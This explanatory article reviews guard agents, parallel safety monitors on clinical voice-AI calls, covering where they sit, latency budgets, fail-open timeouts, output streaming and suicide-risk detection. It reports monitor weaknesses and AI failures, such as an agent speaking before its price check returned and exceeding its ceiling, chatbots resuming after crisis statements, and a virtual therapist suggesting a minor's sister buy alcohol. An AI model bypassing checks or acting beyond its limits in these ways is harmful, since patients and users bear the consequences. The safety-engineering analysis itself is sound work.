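# Guard agents in clinical voice AI: parallel safety checks on live patient calls

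## What is a guard agent, and why add one to a medical phone call?

Hospitals and clinics have begun to use voice agents, computer systems that hold spoken conversations with patients, for some of their phone calls. A large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, produces the agent's words. Some developers also run guard agents, or guards, on the same call. Each guard checks for one kind of danger, such as a wrong dose or a hint of suicide, and can change the course of the conversation or bring in a nurse. The general model that talks with the patient is called the conversational model.

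Most of these calls are routine. In November 2026 Amazon's cloud business extended its voice agents to incoming calls about bookings and prescriptions, and one of its directors said up to 60% of patient calls were about routine matters, as Kayser reported in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026). Other agents call patients. *Using a Multilingual AI Care Agent to Reduce Disparities* describes calls to 1,878 patients who were due for colorectal cancer screening and whom e-mail was unlikely to reach. The agent explained the screening and arranged delivery of home test kits. Hospitals also phone patients after discharge, and *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, a quasi-randomised trial, reports strong evidence that these follow-up calls work. Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of automated calls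 to people with an irregular heartbeat, described in *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*. A few agents handle calls that bear more directly on clinical decisions. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites, after a pilot cut the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026) in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*.

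*How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) sorts voice agents' tasks into three tiers of risk: scheduling and billing are low, reminders and preventive outreach are moderate, and medical advice and triage are high. But patients do not keep to the purpose of the call. *Introducing Clinical Escalations*, a post by Infinitus, which sells a guard agent, gives the example of a patient who asks about a refill and mentions having taken the wrong dose. The usual safeguard, a recording that tells callers to hang up and dial 911 in an emergency, relies on the patient to recognize the emergency.

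In an invented example, a voice agent phones a woman with heart failure a week after she comes home from hospital. It follows a script much like the one for this condition in *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024). The agent confirms her name and date of birth, goes through her medicines and doses, and asks about breathlessness and swelling. It also asks whether she has gained more than two pounds in a day or five in a week, and whether she needs more pillows at night. When asked about her medicines, she says that she sometimes takes a second tablet of digoxin, a heart medicine whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one, "to be safe". Some minutes later, while the agent is explaining the low-salt diet, she says that there is "not much point going on". She might mean the diet. A good nurse would stop at both remarks, although neither contains a word that sounds like an emergency.

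### From the patient's voice to the reply

Between the end of the patient's sentence and the start of the answer, a typical system goes through four steps.

The system first has to decide that the patient has finished speaking. End-of-speech detection usually relies on voice activity detection, which separates speech from silence, but a silent patient may not have finished. *Voice, Safety, and Latency* (Muppalla, Perkari and Jhaveri, 2026), written by engineers at Hippocratic AI, the company behind the Polaris voice system, lists other reasons for silence: a hesitation, a pause for emphasis, a bad line, or somebody walking into the room. It adds that patients often pause just before they disclose something sensitive. A system that responds during that pause may miss the most important sentence of the call. Adams and colleagues, who are academics, call current detection fragile. Amigo's *Voice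 Agent*, the documentation of another commercial system, describes confidence thresholds that customers can adjust to balance a quick answer against the risk of cutting the caller off. This setting also affects the guards because it determines where a turn ends, a turn being one uninterrupted contribution by the patient or the system. If the system cuts in after "not much point", its guards have only half a sentence to check.

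Speech recognition then converts the audio into a transcript. Muppalla and colleagues put the accuracy of general-purpose recognition at about 95% on everyday speech and 70–80% in clinical settings without special tuning, with errors concentrated on rare words. They cite no study for those numbers, but lower accuracy in clinical settings is plausible because drug names are rare words. Short answers can also be transcribed wrongly. In a conference talk, *200 Million Patient Interactions Later*, Muppalla (2026) mentions "five" coming out as "fine". Every later step works from the transcript, so if "digoxin" turns into some other word, the conversational model and a guard that reads text both get the wrong word.

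The conversational model writes the reply, and speech synthesis turns it into sound. Muppalla and colleagues estimate that the language model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds and the whole round trip, including the network, takes 470 to 3,250. They set 1.5 seconds as the upper limit for what still feels like live conversation, so the slowest round trips are too long even without a guard. Newer models go directly from speech to speech, but the same engineers say that most systems still pass through text.

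### Three kinds of guard

A guard can be a set of fixed rules, a trained classifier, or a language model with one narrow task.

With fixed rules, a programmer specifies each trigger and what happens after it. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system with hard-coded indicators for life-threatening states, including chest pain, severe bleeding and suicidal ideation. A match sends the patient to a clinician without the language model composing an answer. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) puts a rule-based check ahead of the model even in an agent that only books appointments. Rules are quick, and a reviewer can see exactly why one fired. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* also claims that its design protects the most vulnerable patients regardless of how they phrase things. That claim is hard to accept, because a trigger still has to match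 something in the patient's words, and few lists will contain a phrase like "not much point going on".

A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It returns a label or a score, not prose. *ECHO* (2026), which describes a health assistant that can run on local hardware, gives two reasons for using one. Simple rules fall short because surface wording is an unreliable guide to clinical severity, and a safety filter built on a language model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) is too resource-intensive to run before every reply. However, a classifier may give a confident but wrong score to a way of speaking that is missing from its training examples.

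The third option is to give the transcript to a language model with instructions about a single danger. Amigo's *Safety Triage* does this for suicide risk, domestic violence and adverse drug reactions. For suicide risk, the instructions list signs such as farewells that sound final, talk of giving away possessions, and sudden calm after distress. On each turn, the model returns a level of concern from 0 to 3. This kind of guard is the most likely to catch an oblique remark, but it is also the slowest and least predictable. The model does not have to be small. In the 2024 version of Polaris, the specialist models had 50 to 100 billion parameters, about as many as the conversational model, and differed from it in having narrower jobs.

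"Guard agent" is not a standard term. Mukherjee and colleagues used the term "support agents" in 2024, and Hippocratic AI now prefers "supervisor models", as in the "Escalation Supervisor Model" on its public list of skills, *Our Multi-skilled Agents Designed for Healthcare*. Infinitus has a "background observer", and Amigo has a triage evaluation. *CareGuardAI* (2026), which works on text, has a "controller agent" within "multi-agent guardrails".

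Labels for safeguards are inconsistent, so counts of them are hard to interpret. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports over thirty supervisor models, but some of these mainly give the conversational model information, such as what a lab value means, rather than watch for a specific danger. "Guardrail" is an even looser term. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) uses "safety guardrails" for both a content filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs and protocols that instruct the conversational agent to state its limits and redirect the user. The filter is a guard, but the protocols are only as reliable as the agent following them, and nothing checks whether it complied.

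### Why a separate check might help

The first argument is that long calls strain a model's attention. Polaris calls often run past 20 minutes, with several dozen turns on each side, and the model has a long script to finish. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that omissions and misplaced confidence become more likely as the dialogue grows, and that a single model is then a single point of failure. The second part of *Voice, Safety, and Latency* reports that the company's early one-model prototypes levelled off at around 80% accuracy on clinical questions. The post attributes this to inconsistency rather than a lack of knowledge. The prototypes missed a contraindication on one turn and failed to escalate a risk on another, and a bigger model had the same fault. The post describes no test set, and the company sells the alternative to a single model. Still, this fault is the main worry in the invented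 call, where the digoxin remark is one clause among dozens of turns and the model has more of its script to get through.

A second argument for a guard is that developers tune the conversational model for warmth, fluency and getting through the task list. Mukherjee and colleagues split the work partly for this reason, so that specialist models handle accuracy while the conversational model focuses on rapport and bedside manner. A model tuned this way might well respond to the patient's "to be safe" by praising her caution. A medication guard, which doesn't need to maintain rapport, compares what she said with her prescription, and the two disagree.

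A separate guard is also easier to test and maintain. A hospital can measure how often a dose check misses an overdose by running that check alone on a thousand transcripts. When drug guidance changes, developers can replace the guard without retraining anything else. This seems the strongest of the three arguments because it holds even if the conversational model becomes very good.

There is direct evidence from written questions that a narrow extra component helps. *CareGuardAI* put a small language model in front of the one that writes the answer, to classify the risk and generate screening questions. On 466 adversarial patient questions, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. Because the questions were written, the result is weak evidence about attention over a twenty-minute call. Every question was also adversarial, so a system that refused everything would have scored well.

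### False alarms, conflicts and cost

A guard's effect on harmless conversations needs its own measure. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 calls monitored by a guard for suicide risk, 50 contain a real sign of danger.

| | Guard flags the call | Guard stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless calls | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the guard flags (45 of 50, or 90%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone (9,751 of 9,950, or 98%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (45 of 244, or about 18%). Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI*, a consensus framework for health systems by Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, calls for a thoughtful balance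 between precision and recall.

A guard that correctly clears 98% of harmless calls can still be wrong in four flags out of five because dangerous calls are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the same guard would catch 9 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 4%. If a developer publishes only sensitivity, the hospital can't work out how many nurses it needs on standby.

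False alarms also add up across guards. If each guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless calls and their errors are independent, n guards will together flag a share of 1 − 0.98ⁿ of harmless calls, which is 18% for ten guards and 45% for thirty. If a single guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless turns rather than calls, and its errors are independent from turn to turn, it will flag more than half of harmless 40-turn calls at least once.

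Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of their own design, including false positives that feed noise to the conversational model, guards that issue conflicting tasks, and the extra work of training the conversational model to follow the relevant ones. In the invented call, the medication guard may issue a task to ask about the tablets just as the suicide guard issues one to drop everything else, and the patient can listen to only one voice. Muppalla and colleagues call coordination the hard part. Each additional model also adds to the cost of computing during the call.

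The objection most likely to matter in future is that a stronger single model may need fewer guards. Hippocratic AI's audits of live calls give this some support. Mukherjee and colleagues compare GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, with their tuned conversational model running without guards. The error rate falls from 18.0% to 1.5% on lab values and vital signs, and from 10.9% to 3.1% on medicines. On escalation, the judgement of when to bring in a human, it falls only from 15.0% to 7.4%. The company reports far lower rates for the full system, based on its own measurements.

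Developers say the strongest models are too slow for phone calls, and Muppalla describes clinically capable models that take tens of seconds to respond. This argument weakens as fast models improve, and the report that a bigger model did not help dates from early prototypes. If these audits are a fair guide, better conversational models will weaken the case for guards that check lab values well before they affect the case for a guard that decides when to bring in a nurse.

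## How can guards run in parallel without slowing the call?

Every check takes time, and the patient hears any delay in the reply as silence. Whether a guard adds to that delay depends on how fast it is, where it runs, and what the system holds back until the check finishes. Developers have put guards in four places: before the conversational model, alongside it, on its words as they go out to the patient, and on its actions, such as booking an appointment.

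### Where a guard can sit

CareConnect, the booking agent described in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, uses a rule-based filter as a guard. The filter compares each message with lists of English and Arabic patterns before the language model receives it. If the message matches an emergency pattern, the patient gets a fixed instruction to seek emergency help. If it asks for a diagnosis or treatment advice, the patient gets a fixed refusal. In both cases, the system skips the language model.

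Pattern matching is fast enough for this check to run first without the patient noticing. Like other fixed rules, it can miss a paraphrase, although the developers claim minimal false negatives. CareConnect passed 144 of 150 synthetic safety scenarios. The developers' breakdown of failures covers clashing booking requests, lost context and ambiguous dates, but doesn't explain the six failed safety scenarios.

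A slower check can also run before the reply if it is rarely needed. In the 2026 version of Polaris, when speech recognition returns a single word, a second model uses the conversation to weigh that word against similar-sounding ones, such as "five" against "fine". This adds 100 milliseconds to those turns only. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it cut single-word errors from 2.4% to 0.2%.

A parallel guard starts at the same moment as the conversational model and works from the same transcript. Uniphore's *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents*, a post about the company's own system, explains that the guard needs to hold up only the model's actions. While the guard runs, the model can plan, draft its answer and fill in the details of a booking. Until the guard finishes, the system keeps the draft in a buffer and doesn't make the booking.

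OpenAI's developer documentation recommends blocking, where the guard runs first, if starting the main agent is too costly or risky, and parallel running if speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Wasted work matters little on a phone call. The greater danger is that an agent running in parallel may already have cancelled an appointment by the time the guard flags a problem. Parallel running is therefore safe only if the system holds back actions as well as words until the guard has checked them.

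A third kind of guard checks the outgoing words. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes one for a general-purpose agent that works with files and web pages. The agent runs as usual, the system holds its final draft, and the guard decides whether to release or replace it. The developers chose a single check at the end because checking after every step would add a noticeable delay. However, a guard that sees only the final draft can't undo the agent's earlier actions. According to *Runtime Safety*, Amigo's longer account of its safeguards, the company's system has no filter that scans the generated text, and the agent's behaviour depends on its conversation plan, monitors and escalation rules.

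Actions are the easiest thing to check because the model has to request them in a fixed form. Each request, known as a tool call, names another program, such as the scheduler, and supplies values for it. Uniphore checks that the tool exists, that its inputs are named correctly, that the request makes sense at that point in the conversation, and that the values match what the caller said. The first three checks together take less than a millisecond. The fourth may need another language model and take hundreds of milliseconds, so Uniphore reserves it for values with serious consequences, such as medical codes. In CareConnect's tests, 3,283 of 3,462 tool calls were correct, and the developers say validation stopped all the others before they reached the database.

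Polaris also has a verifier that runs after the agent announces an appointment. It checks with the scheduler that the appointment exists, and if it doesn't, the agent can correct itself during the call. In the company's audit of thousands of scheduling interactions, the rate of announced but non-existent appointments fell from 0.49% to 0.13% with this verifier. Mukherjee and colleagues report that slower models caught the rest within minutes, soon enough for staff to call the patient back.

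None of this helps if the agent speaks before the check returns. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents that negotiate freight prices. Two used the usual chain of speech recognition, language model and speech synthesis. The third used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks without those separate stages. The GPT-Live agent began talking before it had the result in 79 of the 121 responses that depended on a price or compensation check. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, above its ceiling of 21,000, after the price tool had rejected the amounts it tried. A dose check that works as a tool call would have the same weakness, so the patient could hear "that's fine" while the check was still running.

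### Polaris, turn by turn

Mukherjee and colleagues describe Polaris in most detail in their 2024 paper. They call the conversational model the primary agent, A₁, and the specialist models support agents, A₂ to Aₙ. The system keeps two records: the conversation history Hₜ, and a state Sₜ that tracks the call's progress. Their Algorithm 1 processes one turn as follows.

1. The system writes a separate prompt for each support agent from the history and the state. It sends all the prompts before it collects any results, so the support agents work at the same time.
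2. It collects their outputs. Each output O consists of named fields with values, not free prose, so ordinary program code can process it.
3. The code updates the state, Sₜ₊₁ = Update(Sₜ, O₂, …, Oₙ). It also extracts tasks, which are short instructions for the primary agent, and gathers them in a set Tₜ₊₁.
4. The system builds the primary agent's prompt from the history, the new state and the tasks, and the primary agent writes the reply.
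5. The system adds the patient's words and the reply to the history.

In the invented call to the woman with heart failure, one model in the medication agent would detect talk of medicines, then another would evaluate it. The agent's output might list the drug as digoxin, the prescribed dose as one tablet and the reported dose as sometimes two. The code would turn this into a task, such as asking how often she takes the second tablet. The primary agent's next prompt would include this task, and she would hear the question in the same voice as before, with no sign that another model was involved.

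Algorithm 1 as printed would be slow because step 4 can't begin until every support agent has answered. The surrounding text describes a more flexible system with two modes. In the synchronous mode, the primary agent waits when its reply depends on a support agent's result, for example when the patient asks about something the system must look up in a database. That turn takes longer. In the asynchronous mode, the primary agent replies without waiting, and the result enters its prompt on a later turn. The average delay stays low because the system doesn't need to invoke every support agent on every turn.

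In asynchronous mode, the first reply after a dangerous remark may not reflect the guard's finding. The agent might thank the patient for being careful with her digoxin, move on to salt intake, and return to the tablets two turns later. That delay is tolerable for a question about how often she takes them, but less so if she has just described a plan to take the whole bottle.

A second problem is that the conversation may have moved on by the time a late result arrives. Polaris removes stale tasks so that outdated instructions don't overburden the primary agent. This is sensible for an offer to explain a lab value that the patient no longer cares about. But a possible digoxin overdose is still urgent after the agent has changed the subject, so age alone would be a bad reason to drop a task.

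The system also has to handle patients who pause mid-sentence. Polaris starts processing as soon as it detects the end of voice activity, and if the patient speaks again, it restarts its models with the fuller text. Suppose a patient says "there's not much point going on", pauses, and adds "about salt, I never touch it". After the restart, the suicide guard checks the whole sentence instead of only the alarming first half. Restarting wastes some computing, and a patient who talks in short bursts could make a slow guard restart several times before it finishes.

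The 2026 version has thirty-odd supervisor models, including checks on identity, overdose and over-the-counter drugs that don't suit the patient's condition. Mukherjee and colleagues again describe two regimes, but the slower one has changed. Synchronous supervisors steer the reply, while asynchronous ones do what the company calls "deep thinking", in which the system pauses and verifies before a sensitive action. On that description, a slow check no longer has to catch up with the conversation, because the sensitive action waits until the check is done. The paper's main comparison gives a median of 400 milliseconds for the conversational model to begin its answer, but no corresponding figure for the full set of models.

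### How much time a guard has

The wait that matters runs from the end of the patient's speech to the first sound of the answer. Mukherjee and colleagues write it as a sum:

time to first audio = end-of-speech detection + recognition + first token + synthesis + playout

A token is the unit of text a language model writes, either a word or part of one. Playout is the short delay before received audio is played. The company allows 150 to 300 milliseconds for detection and recognition together and 100 to 200 milliseconds for synthesis. With about 500 milliseconds for the first token, the total stays below roughly one second under typical conditions.

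In an example turn, the finished transcript takes 250 milliseconds, the first token another 500, and audible speech, including playout, another 150, so the patient hears the answer after 900 milliseconds. The table shows how different guards change that delay when they find nothing wrong.

| Arrangement | Guard finishes at | Patient hears the reply at |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 900 ms |
| 300 ms guard, runs before the model | 550 ms | 1,200 ms |
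| 300 ms guard, starts with the model | 550 ms | 900 ms |
| 900 ms guard, starts with the model, system doesn't wait | 1,150 ms | 900 ms |
| 900 ms guard, starts with the model, system waits | 1,150 ms | 1,150 ms |

The 300-millisecond guard adds no delay when it starts at the same time as the model, because it finishes 350 milliseconds before the patient would hear the reply. The 900-millisecond guard finishes 250 milliseconds after the reply begins, or delays the reply by 250 milliseconds if the system waits for it.

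When the guard does find a danger, at 550 milliseconds, the conversational model has already been working for 300 milliseconds on an answer that doesn't account for it. If the system discards that answer and starts again with a new instruction, the patient hears the better reply at 550 + 500 + 150 = 1,200 milliseconds, the same as if the guard had run first. Parallel running therefore delays only the flagged turns. If a guard flags 2% of turns, the average extra wait is 6 milliseconds, compared with 300 for a guard that always runs first.

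In this example a guard has 650 milliseconds between the transcript and the first sound. Uniphore puts small classifiers at 40 to 50 milliseconds, which fits easily, and language models with eight billion parameters or more at 600 or longer, which leaves at most 50 to spare. When several synchronous guards run in parallel, the response has to wait for the slowest one. If each of thirty guards overruns the 650 milliseconds on 1% of turns, independently of the others, at least one of them will overrun on 26% of turns. A guard's average speed doesn't show how often it overruns, which matters most here.

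A model that reprocesses the whole conversation on every turn gets slower as the call goes on. Polaris sends all turns of a call to the same server, which stores the computation for earlier turns. Its developer estimates that this cuts the time to read the conversation from about 450 milliseconds to 25. Amigo's triage guard avoids this slowdown by reading only the last ten turns, unless the customer changes the setting.

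Independent measurements suggest a total of 900 milliseconds is optimistic. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same recorded lines to their three agents and timed the answers from the listener's side. The median wait was 2.6 seconds with Pipecat and 3.1 with LiveKit, two software frameworks for building voice agents, and 2.4 with GPT-Live. The frameworks' own figures were 9% and 22% too low, mostly because they left out audio travel time. A tool call added about a second in all three. The tests were negotiations with one recorded speaker and no telephone network, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a patient call, but systems will probably still log shorter waits than callers experience.

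Slower systems give guards more time to run without delaying the reply. With Pipecat, the final transcript was ready about 230 milliseconds after the speaker stopped, and the median wait without a tool call was 1.8 seconds, so a guard would have had around a second and a half. The system spends part of that time deciding whether the speaker has finished. LiveKit already uses this interval to start its language model early, and a guard could start then too, as long as the system discards the result if the speaker goes on. As developers shorten the wait for the first token, guards lose the same amount of time.

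### Words on their way to the patient

The agent's words are harder to check than the patient's because the system starts speaking before its answer is complete. The conversational model streams its text to the synthesizer in small pieces. If the fiftieth piece contains the wrong dose, the patient may already have heard much of the sentence. Uniphore describes three ways to deal with this but is satisfied with none of them.

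The simplest method is to buffer the entire answer and check it before speaking, which Uniphore estimates adds one to three seconds of silence. A sliding window checks the most recent stretch of text at intervals. This is quicker, but it can miss a problem that spans two windows, and it sends the guard many requests. Token-level classification scores each new token or small chunk as it appears, which avoids the wait, but a single token carries little context. In the list of examples for its guardrail software, OpenAI labels one output mode "Streaming (fast)" and the other "Blocking (slow)".

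Researchers have improved the token-level approach by training models on unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) presents a monitor that runs in parallel with the language model and checks each new token as it arrives. It was trained on 29,000 prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a guard called StreamGuard to forecast whether a response is likely to become harmful. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no harmful instruction yet, but most continuations would.

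To produce a training target, they had four language models each continue an unfinished answer four times. An existing guard scored every completed answer for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and the target was the average:

v̂ₜ = (1/M) Σₘ O(x, y₍≤ₜ₎, ỹ⁽ᵐ⁾)

Here x is the user's message, y₍≤ₜ₎ is the answer so far, ỹ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the m-th continuation, O is the harm score, and M is the number of continuations (16 in this case). A harmless opening such as "The" gets a low score because answers that start this way are usually harmless, even if this particular answer later becomes harmful.

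In a test on 813 unsafe written answers, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers chosen because they resembled unsafe ones. The guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so errors like these are a bigger obstacle than speed.

"On time" in that test means by the end of the unsafe sentence, which could be too late on a phone call. But a language model usually writes much faster than a voice speaks. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say. A system could therefore hold the first sentence until the guard has checked it, then check each later sentence while the previous one is playing. If the model writes 40 tokens a second, a first sentence of 20 tokens would add half a second to the wait in the earlier example, for a total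 of 1.4 seconds. Mukherjee and colleagues aim for roughly one second. But the first sentence is the most important one to hold, because it was the unsafe one in 91% of the answers in StreamGuard's test set, although those were not medical conversations.

A general harm detector would still miss many clinical errors. "You can take two tablets" is harmless unless this patient's prescribed dose is one. A guard can catch that error only if it has the patient's record and enough of the sentence to identify the drug and the number of tablets.

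If a guard flags a problem too late, the system has to retract something the patient has already heard. A text chat can delete a message, but a voice agent has to correct itself aloud. It must stop the synthesizer and discard any audio waiting to play, and then the conversational model must acknowledge the mistake and give the right information. The patient then has both the wrong instruction and the right one to remember.

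The system must also correct its own record of the conversation. In one of the Pipecat calls, the simulated carrier said "Ok" while the agent was still naming its price. The agent stopped and registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos, although the carrier had asked for 18,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues traced the error to the log, which contained the agent's full message, including a closing question about whether they had a deal. The carrier had heard only the beginning, but the language model treated "Ok" as the answer to that question. An "ok" or similar murmur led directly to a registered agreement in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls.

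A guard's interruption could cause the same confusion. Suppose a guard cuts the agent off halfway through "Take one tablet a day, and call us if you feel sick or your vision changes. Is that clear?" and the patient murmurs "mm-hm". If the log keeps the full message, the patient appears to have confirmed a warning she never heard. Any guard that later reads the log will count the warning as given.

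### When a guard doesn't answer in time

A synchronous guard needs a timeout, a limit on how long the system waits for its result. If the timeout expires, the system can either fail open, continuing the call without the result, or fail closed, holding back the reply.

Amigo runs two kinds of guard in parallel with its agent. The first converts each utterance into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares it with descriptions of topics such as requests for dosing advice. If the similarity passes a threshold, the second guard reviews the remark in context. Most turns therefore need little computation, but a remark that scores below the threshold never reaches the second guard. Amigo suggests starting with a threshold of 0.80 to 0.85 and warns that a threshold of 0.95 misses indirect references.

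The other guard, the triage evaluation, runs a language model on every turn, independently of the first filter. The default model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Amigo chose for speed. The evaluation runs in parallel with the agent. If it exceeds a timeout set by the customer, the agent answers without it, so the guard fails open. Amigo says that triage adds no latency to the response. Strictly, that is true only when the guard finishes before the agent's answer is ready, because the timeout would be unnecessary if the agent never waited for the guard.

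If the guard times out and fails open on one turn, it can still catch the missed remark on the next, because the triage model reads the last ten turns. This doesn't help if the patient hangs up first or the timeouts continue. Amigo's documentation doesn't specify whether a late result also counts. The guard can also add up weak signals across the call. A patient who says she is "tired of dealing with everything" and later "I just want it to be over" might score 1 out of 3 each time, and the two together can trigger the same response as a single 3. No triage template is active by default, so customers have to turn one on, and they can turn the monitoring off for an entire service.

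Failing open is also the default in OpenAI's guardrail software. If a guard can't run, for instance because its model name is misspelled, the software reports that the guard was not triggered and continues. A program that checks only this result can't distinguish a harmless message from an unchecked one. OpenAI calls this behavior "fail-safe mode", although in engineering a fail-safe device stops in a safe condition when it breaks. Developers can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead.

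Failing open is easiest to justify on the phone, because the alternative is silence, and a patient who hears nothing may hang up. A short phrase can fill some of that silence. GPT-Live often said "mm" or "let me check" before its answer, so the listener heard a first sound about half a second sooner than with Pipecat, although the content came no sooner. A voice agent could do the same during a slow dose check, but "one moment, please" might be worse than silence after a remark about suicide.

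A system can handle guard timeouts differently depending on what the agent is doing. If the medication guard times out while the agent is explaining the low-salt diet, the agent can continue. If the patient has asked for a digoxin refill, the system can hold the order until the guard finishes its check, and the patient won't notice if the order goes to the pharmacy ten seconds later.

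## How does a guard recognise suicide risk in conversation?

A suicide guard has to infer what a patient means, which is often unclear from the words alone, as with "not much point going on" in the invented call. Most of the evidence on how well guards do this comes from typed conversations, not phone calls.

### Why a word list isn't enough

The simplest suicide guard is a list of words such as "suicide", "kill" and "end it all". A patient with heart failure might make any of the invented remarks below, and the word list misclassifies most of them.

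| Remark | Word list | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "This cough is killing me" | Flags it | A figure of speech |
| "My brother killed himself when I was young" | Flags it | A past event in someone else's life |
| "I tried to kill myself at nineteen" | Flags it | A past attempt, more worrying if she links it to how she feels now |
| "They'd all manage better without me" | Misses it | Possible suicidal thoughts |
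| "I won't be needing the refill" | Misses it | Depends on the rest of the call |

The misses are hard to fix by adding phrases. Clinicians distinguish active suicidal ideation (thoughts of killing oneself) from passive ideation, such as a wish not to wake up. People can express passive ideation in ordinary words. A list that included "no point" would catch some of these statements, but it would also flag unrelated complaints, such as a caller saying there is no point trying to park at the hospital.

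*MindGuard*, a post by the digital-health company Sword Health about its own guard, argues that false alarms also do harm, because needless interruptions erode trust and discourage people from disclosing more. In the post's example of a miss, "She pushes me, so I push her back" may describe the abuse of an elderly relative, although no single word is alarming.

A guard often needs the preceding conversation to judge whether a remark signals suicide risk. "I won't be needing the refill" is harmless if the patient's doctor has just stopped the drug, but alarming if she has spent five minutes saying that nobody would miss her. Short answers depend on context even more. If the agent asks whether she has thought about harming herself and she says "sometimes", a guard that reads only her answer cannot tell what "sometimes" refers to.

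*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind Sword Health's guard, defines the task turn by turn. At turn t, the guard receives the new message mₜ and the history m₁, …, mₜ₋₁. It uses the history to interpret the new message, and returns a label yₜ for that message only. A conversation can therefore become safe again, for instance when a speaker withdraws a threat or asks for help.

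### What counts as risk

A guard also needs a definition of what it is looking for. Farinhas and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to define three classes:

- **Safe** covers ordinary therapy topics, including symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma with no sign of current risk, and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work".
- **Self-harm** covers direct or indirect suicidal thoughts, questions about methods, extreme hopelessness that points to future intent, and past attempts that the speaker connects with the present.
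- **Harm to others** covers threats against identifiable people and the abuse or neglect of a child or dependent adult.

The two unsafe classes are separate because they lead to different duties. Self-harm calls for a risk assessment and a safety plan. A threat or an admission of abuse may legally require a clinician to protect someone or make a report.

*Between Help and Harm* uses six categories of mental health crisis, with 2,252 examples selected from more than 239,000 messages in public datasets. More categories allow a more specific response, but leave fewer examples of each for training and testing. Amigo's 0-to-3 scale preserves weak signals that a yes-or-no label would lose.

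These definitions differ most on passive ideation. MindGuard's training data counts it as safe if the speaker also has strong protective factors, circumstances that lower the risk, such as close family. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, includes an item on "thoughts that you would be better off dead" and has no such exception. Suppose the woman in the invented call said she'd be better off dead, but that she had her grandchildren to think of. Her statement might be safe under MindGuard's definition but would count as a positive answer on the PHQ-9. A developer can therefore report higher sensitivity just by using a definition that leaves out the difficult cases.

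### Can the conversational model do it alone?

Early chatbots were slow to react. Heston (2023), in *Safety of Large Language Models in Addressing Depression*, tested 25 counselling agents built on ChatGPT-3.5 by sending them fixed series of increasingly worrying statements. In a series of nine based on the PHQ-9, the agents first recommended a human after about four statements on average, and typically ended the conversation only after the ninth. Two of the 25 gave a suicide hotline number. The agents stopped late partly because only the ninth statement mentioned thoughts of death or self-harm. More worryingly, 22 agents resumed the conversation when the simulated patient went back to milder statements.

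In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) tested a virtual therapist, a talking face on a screen that used speech recognition, GPT-4o and speech synthesis. Its prompt included instructions to recognise risk and give out crisis hotlines, but no guard ran in parallel. Two psychotherapists each played a patient in 12 scenarios, six about suicide and six about alcohol or drugs. Two other psychotherapists rated the 24 recorded conversations, which were in German and lasted about three minutes each.

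The raters found a problematic response in seven conversations (29%), but the sample was small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 49%. Three of the seven were about suicide. All the worst ratings concerned alcohol, including a reply suggesting that an underage user's older sister could buy it for them. On suicide, the agent generally avoided dangerous information but sometimes failed to offer help, despite its prompt. Yet the therapists who had played the patients gave every conversation the lowest possible score on a question about whether the agent had provided risky information.

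Rolvien and colleagues call for separate risk-detection models that run alongside the language model. Their pilot supports this only indirectly. It shows how one prompted model failed, but it did not test whether a guard would have caught the failures.

Newer evidence suggests that recognising danger and responding to it are separate problems. *Large language models for late-life depression* tested three general chatbots on depression in older people, who receive many of the calls hospitals make after discharge. ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 48 of 60 responses, but gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30. The figures were 42 of 60 and 8 of 30 for Gemini, and 34 of 60 and 4 of 30 for Doubao. A guard that triggers a fixed response could therefore help even when the conversational model has already noticed the danger.

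### How Sword Health trained MindGuard

MindGuard is a pair of language models, with four and eight billion parameters, that only classify a user's latest message. Real crises are too rare in ordinary conversations to provide enough training examples, so Farinhas and colleagues generated the examples.

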